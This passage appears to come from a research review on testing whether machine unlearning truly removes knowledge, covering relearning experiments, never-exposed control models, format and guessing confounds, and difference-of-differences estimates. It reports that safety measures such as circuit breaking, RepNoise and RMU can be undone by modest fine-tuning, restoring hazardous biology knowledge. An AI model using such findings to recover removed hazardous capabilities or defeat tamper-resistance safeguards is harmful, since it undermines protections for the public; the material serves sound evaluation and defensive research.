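In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared models with almost identical behaviour. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until the two models' outputs nearly matched. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

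When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the others at every learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) they tried. The third model learned about as slowly as the English-only model, so the imitation training had not caused the speed-up. They found the same pattern when the lost ability was multiplication and division. So a model can behave as if it never learned something even though its weights still make it easy to relearn.

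This comparison doesn't fully rule out learning-to-learn, because a model that has learned two languages may learn any further language faster. Teaching all three models a language that none had seen would test this. If the formerly bilingual model had a similar lead in that language, its advantage would not be specific to Korean.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested individual facts using TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. It took several unlearned models and a model retrained without the forget set, then fine-tuned them all on that set. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation or "I don't know" training recovered quickly. The retrained model resisted more than any unlearned model, including the one treated with the paper's own method. However, the paper scored recovery by word overlap, so part of the difference may be style.

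Models never exposed to the material can also serve as a control for benign relearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. Fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal activity on such topics. The Wikipedia text evidently didn't teach the answers, so the circuit-broken models must have retained them.

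### When slow relearning only means resistance to training

A never-exposed model is a fair baseline only if it and the unlearned model are equally easy to train. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) give reason to check this, using image generators. They made some generators unlearn the digit 1 in MNIST (handwritten digits) and others unlearn male faces in CelebA (celebrity photographs). They then trained each generator for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images and, for comparison, did the same with a generator that had learned only the retained images.

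They measured the change in the proportion of generated images from the forgotten class, then divided it by the change in the never-exposed generator. This ratio compares amounts recovered rather than times, so a value above 1 suggests surviving knowledge. Their own unlearning method, UNO, scored 0.270 for digits and 1.357 for faces. The other methods scored at most 0.315 for digits and at least 1.329 for faces. Each value comes from a single run scored on 128 generated images, so the small differences between methods mean little.

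The faces had evidently left a trace. Complete removal should give a value near 1, because a model with no trace of a digit should learn it as easily as one never trained on it. Mandal and Gottwald take the digits' low value, 0.270, as a sign of successful unlearning, but it suggests that unlearning made the digit harder to learn, which could happen whether or not a trace remained. Gradient ascent scored zero on the digits, and it had also damaged the generator so badly that its images were unrecognisable.

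*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same problem in language models. After a short relearning test, a model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, and so did models that unlearning had barely changed, since these had little to regain. Ranking the models only by how little accuracy they regained would have placed both of these groups above the RMU models.

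Some methods aim to make a model hard to fine-tune. One of these, RepNoise, adds noise to the internal activity that harmful text produces. Deeb and Roger tested it with a wide range of learning rates and training lengths and found settings that restored held-out accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned original model. An evaluator who tried only one or two settings might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

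Even in a model that trains normally, relearning may be slow because the answer is deeply suppressed. Suppose each training step doubles the odds of the right answer. A model that starts with odds of one in a thousand needs about 10 steps to reach even odds, while a model that starts at one in a million needs about 20. The second model may still have kept just as much of the original knowledge elsewhere in its weights.

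*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text that left out some of the rules. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the more steps the network later needed to produce the missing rules again. The paper attributes this delay to the rules becoming less and less probable. It also reports how long a network with random weights took to learn the grammar, but this isn't a never-exposed baseline. The random network has to learn the remaining rules too, so it could be slower even if the fine-tuned network had lost every trace of the missing ones.

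JensUn's results have the same ambiguity. After 200 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on the retain set raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 0% to 23%. After 400 steps, it raised accuracy only from 1% to 3%. The extra steps may have removed more of the knowledge or suppressed it more deeply.

### Teaching invented facts in the same run

Teaching one model old and new facts together can cancel out differences in trainability. This corresponds directly to the new-item control in human experiments, but no published study of language models appears to have used it.

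Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birthdays comes close to separating residual knowledge from fast new learning. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, or about 49 correct answers out of 157, compared with 39 expected from guessing. Because this was the best of several attempts, it is consistent with chance, and it supports their assumption that one birthday doesn't reveal another. But the model was never trained on the test items, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly it could learn new birthdays.

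The missing experiment would need two sets of invented people, A and B, from the same random generator. One copy of a model would learn and then unlearn A, and another would learn and then unlearn B. The experimenter would then fine-tune both copies on a shuffled mixture of A and B, testing them on each set at regular intervals. Each set is old for one copy and new for the other, so averaging the difference between old and new sets across the two copies would remove any effect of one set being harder.

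Suppose that after 20 training steps, a never-exposed model gives 35% of the birth years correctly. An unlearned model that has become harder to train gives 30% of the old birth years and 12% of the new ones correctly. Its 18-point advantage on the old facts suggests that it retained some knowledge of them. Comparing it only with the never-exposed model would miss this, because 30% is below 35%.

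Some of that advantage could come from familiarity with the names. The experimenter could check this by swapping birth years among the forgotten people, as Nelson did with the partners in forgotten word pairs.

Unlearning can also suppress the old answers so strongly that they become less likely than new ones. The old facts would then take longer to learn than new facts, and the savings would be negative. By Deeb and Roger's strict standard, the old facts still haven't been removed. If a model rates 1948 as an exceptionally unlikely founding date for the World Health Organization, its weights still depend on the true date, and someone could find the answer by looking for the option rated least likely.

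Results with invented facts may not carry over to facts from a model's original training. Deeb and Roger also made models learn and then unlearn the invented birthdays. When the unlearning method was gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, compared with at least 88% for real facts. They suspect that brief fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to remove. A method could therefore pass the test with invented birthdays and still leave older knowledge in place.

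### Question formats and lucky guesses

Fine-tuning can raise scores even when there is nothing to recover. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU was written, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other questions from the same collection rose significantly. They attribute the gain to patterns shared by the two sets of questions, which let a model do well on one after training on the other.

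The model may have learned how to answer questions in this form, or what the right option tends to look like. It may also have inferred some answers, since the collection has ten questions about each author and someone's nationality is a good clue to their birthplace. Keeping all the questions about one author on the same side of the split would prevent such inferences, but it wouldn't stop the model from learning the format.

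Format also affects how fast knowledge returns. Feng and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology from one model using multiple-choice questions and from another using ordinary text, then fine-tuned each on retained material in both formats. Relearning usually took fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that questions of the same form restored more names than questions about the same authors did.

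The result also depends on the scoring rule. An evaluator can check which letter, A to D, the model assigns the highest probability, or compare the probabilities of the answers written out in full. After fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues' unlearned models tended to match the original model's accuracy when scored by letter, but they did not recover in the same way when scored by full text, particularly after negative preference optimisation.

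Recovery also varies with the mix of training data. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, training on forget and retain data together led to more recovery than training on either alone. A never-exposed model therefore has to be trained on the same data as the unlearned model, in the same format and for the same number of steps.

It also provides a better guessing baseline than the nominal 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option would score 46% on the standard test of hazardous biology. They showed three other models the options without the questions, and each chose correctly at least half the time. All three got the same 405 questions right. The researchers had also trained a model on data with much of the relevant text filtered out. It still scored 57% on those 405 questions, compared with 34% on the remaining 868.

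They then checked whether the filtered model did worse than an unfiltered one only because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned both on nearly 99,000 such questions, leaving out any that might teach the hazardous material. On the 868 harder questions, the unfiltered model improved by 2.07 points and the filtered one by 1.96. These gains differ by only 0.11 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap of almost ten points between the models.

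The same calculation works for unlearning. In this hypothetical example, an unlearned model and one never exposed to the forget set receive the same fine-tuning on part of that set, then answer four-option questions about the rest.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 28% | 58% | 30 points |
| Never-exposed | 26% | 38% | 12 points |
| Difference | 2 points | 20 points | 18 points |

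The never-exposed model gains 12 points from better guessing, inference and practice with the format. Subtracting that gain from the unlearned model's 30-point gain leaves a *difference of differences* of 18 points, which is the estimated contribution of surviving knowledge.

The subtraction assumes that the unlearned model would also have gained 12 points if nothing had survived. If general repair improved its guessing and raised that gain to, say, 20 points, only 10 points would come from surviving knowledge. The experimenter could check this by testing both models on invented facts, written in the same format, that neither has seen. If the unlearned model improves more on those too, 18 points overestimates the surviving knowledge.

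Gains are also hard to compare when models start from different scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares two unlearning methods at points where their models have nearly equal accuracy on the forget set, then applies Deeb and Roger's held-out test. But two models can both score at chance while one has suppressed the answers much more deeply.

A difference of differences also combines the chance errors in four scores. With 157 held-out questions, the 95% range for the 18-point result would be about 3 to 33 points if the four scores were independent. Comparing the models question by question would usually narrow that range, because both answer the same questions before and after fine-tuning.
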